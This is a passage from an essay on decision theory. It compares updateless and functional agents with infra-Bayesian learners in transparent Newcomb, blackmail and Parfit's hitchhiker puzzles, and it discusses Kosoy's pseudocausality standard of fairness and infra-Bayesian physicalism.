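Updateless and functional agents take the million, and they are willing to follow a plan even in a situation that shouldn't have arisen. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a blackmailer who has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if published. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The blackmailer is a perfect predictor, but if Fiona, the functional agent, receives the demand anyway, Fiona refuses. Fiona would also refuse if the blackmailer wrongly expected payment 0.09% of the time, because refusing would then cost $900 on average and paying would cost $1,000.

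An infra-Bayesian agent would also refuse the demand. Its hypothesis does not specify the forecast, so the demand is consistent with a forecast that the agent will pay. Refusing contradicts that forecast. A learner can therefore respond well to some events that a perfect predictor would never bring about.

Parfit's hitchhiker is a harder case for Kosoy's standard. Yudkowsky uses it to answer people who call these puzzles artificial. In his version, the driver would spend $20 on food and petrol to rescue the man and wants $100 in return. She isn't trying to reward irrationality, and Yudkowsky asks what use it is to object that real life is unfair. If the driver predicts perfectly, the puzzle isn't pseudocausal, so Kosoy's standard doesn't require a learner to win it, even though a learner who loses is left in the desert. Someone designing an agent that might need such a rescue would have good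 reason to build in the willingness to pay, even if the agent could never have learned it. A driver who sometimes predicts wrongly wouldn't help the agent learn much, because an agent that might die in the desert can't count on many attempts.

Kosoy reports that Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the theory of agents, would sacrifice Bayesian updating for reflective consistency. She agrees that this is necessary to some extent, but thinks one can take it too far.

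Garrabrant's example of refusing to update is a married couple choosing a home. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob prefers Boston more strongly, so if these were the only options they would choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like much better than either. They agree to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, since Bob does so well in the more likely case. When the job falls through, they move to Atlanta, whereas a couple that considered only the remaining options would have moved to Boston.

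The couple's example supports sticking to a plan when the other outcome was a real possibility, as infra-Bayesian agents do in counterfactual mugging. It doesn't settle whether an agent should also stick to a plan for an event that had no chance of happening.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* is closer to Kosoy's view. An updateless agent keeps the commitments its earlier self would have made, based on what that self believed. If those beliefs were bad enough, the agent may follow a foolish strategy forever. In versions where the agent also keeps its early beliefs about mathematics, a mathematical mistake could have the same effect.

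The essay suggests an evidential agent that chooses policies instead of single actions and uses everything it currently knows. Such an agent should succeed at the Newcomb-like puzzles it foresees. If it already believed in a perfect Omega, it could adopt policy 1/2 before the forecast, but it would need some reason to believe in Omega. The essay also warns that an agent free to rewrite itself might make bad commitments when it is first created, when it knows almost nothing.

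Others reject the demand for consistency over time. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, appeals to "time-slice rationality", Hedden's idea that a person at different times is not a single decision-maker. On that view, an agent looking at the million need not follow a plan it made before it looked. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls the functional theory's recommendation in the transparent puzzle "insane".

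These objections don't support Kosoy's distinction, because they apply just as much when Omega makes mistakes. In that case, an infra-Bayesian agent with enough rounds leaves the thousand behind, and Kosoy thinks it should. Yudkowsky replies to this kind of objection that people can never change theories if they judge a new one by whether each of its choices looks sensible under their current theory. He would instead compare how much money the agents end up with.

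### Statistics and logical dependence

Another critic takes the failure as a sign that infra-Bayesianism should focus on what logically causes an agent's program to succeed, rather than on which actions do well across a probability distribution. What the agent would do with a full box follows from its program, whether or not it ever sees one. An agent that understood this dependence wouldn't need to observe a full box to know that its plan for one matters. The critic expects progress on the transparent puzzle to come from a better treatment of uncertainty about logic.

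Kosoy replies that infra-Bayesian hypotheses do describe the internal structure of these puzzles, but grants that the critic has a point. An agent's beliefs have to take a form it can learn, and can't just be "a god-given system of logical relationships".

Fiona's success depends on such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares give her a diagram in which both her action and Omega's forecast depend on the output of her decision procedure, and they test their agents only in situations that the agents' models describe accurately. They use Fiona to show what an agent should do once it understands this dependence, whereas Kosoy asks how an agent could come to understand it.

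### Agents that look for themselves in the world

Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed a variant, infra-Bayesian physicalism, that deals with logical dependence more directly. An ordinary infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes what the agent will observe after each action. A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief, from an outside view of the world, about the physical universe and the outputs of computer programs, including the agent's own.

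The agent then has to find itself in that world. Kosoy explained the method to Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, with the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room:

1. The agent supposes that its program, given the sight of a red room, outputs "raise the left hand".
2. It then supposes that the program outputs "raise the right hand" instead.
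3. If the hypothesis gives a different physical world in each case, the world must be running the agent's program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

If the two cases give partly overlapping probability distributions, the world runs the program with a probability that depends on the size of the overlap.

In the full-box form, Omega would put something different in the box if the agent's program gave a different output on seeing a full box. So by this test, the world counts as running the program on the input "full box", even if Omega never shows the agent a full box. This is probably why a physicalist agent can take its response to a full box into account.

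Kosoy first thought that physicalism supported her argument about fairness, but her spouse, Marcus, pointed out that she was misdescribing her own theory. She now says that a physicalist agent takes only the large box in a straightforward repeated version of the full-box puzzle, and that pseudocausality is not quite the right standard of fairness for such agents. She stated this informally, without a proof. If it is correct, her argument from learning applies only to agents whose hypotheses cover just actions and observations, and any impossibility theorem would have to be limited in the same way.

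Physicalist agents still don't always choose as updateless agents do, and Kosoy gives two examples. In one, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the large box if and only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. The agent is not allowed to choose at random. Suppose it presses A and Omega forecasts correctly.

| After pressing A | After pressing B, which it doesn't do | Large box | What the agent gets |
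|---|---|---|---|
| takes one | takes one | full | $1,000,000 |
| takes one | takes both | empty | $0 |
| takes both | takes one | empty | $1,000 |
| takes both | takes both | empty | $1,000 |

An updateless agent chooses the top row. A physicalist agent that intends to press A may regard an agent that pressed B as "not really me", and therefore as unpredictable. For all it knows, Omega expects that other agent to take both boxes, so the large box is empty whatever the physicalist agent does after pressing A. It can be sure of getting $1,000 only by taking both, so it might do that. The ban on random choice matters because an agent that tossed a coin to pick the button would sometimes press each one, and so could show Omega what it does after either.

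In Kosoy's other example, the agent sees a green or a red light, presses A or B, and then plays Newcomb's problem. The light is always red, but Omega fills the box if the agent would take one box after seeing green and pressing A, or after seeing green and pressing B.

| If the light were green | When the light is red | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| takes one | takes one | $1,000,000 |
| takes one | takes both | $1,001,000 |
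| takes both | takes one | $0 |
| takes both | takes both | $1,000 |

An updateless agent plans to take one box on green and both on red, and gets $1,001,000. A physicalist agent might take both boxes on either color and get $1,000. If it remembered seeing a green light, it would conclude that its assumptions about the world needed revising, and would have no reason to keep trusting its beliefs about Omega.

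Kosoy's argument from learning is much stronger here than in the full-box form. An agent can make full boxes appear by planning to leave the thousand behind, but no plan makes the light turn green. The buttons are an intermediate case, because the agent can reach either situation but never both in the same round. Kosoy has allowed that there may be a standard of fairness weaker than pseudocausality but stronger than the updateless one. Such a standard could count the full-box puzzle as fair and the green light as unfair, but anyone proposing it would also have to say whether the buttons are fair.
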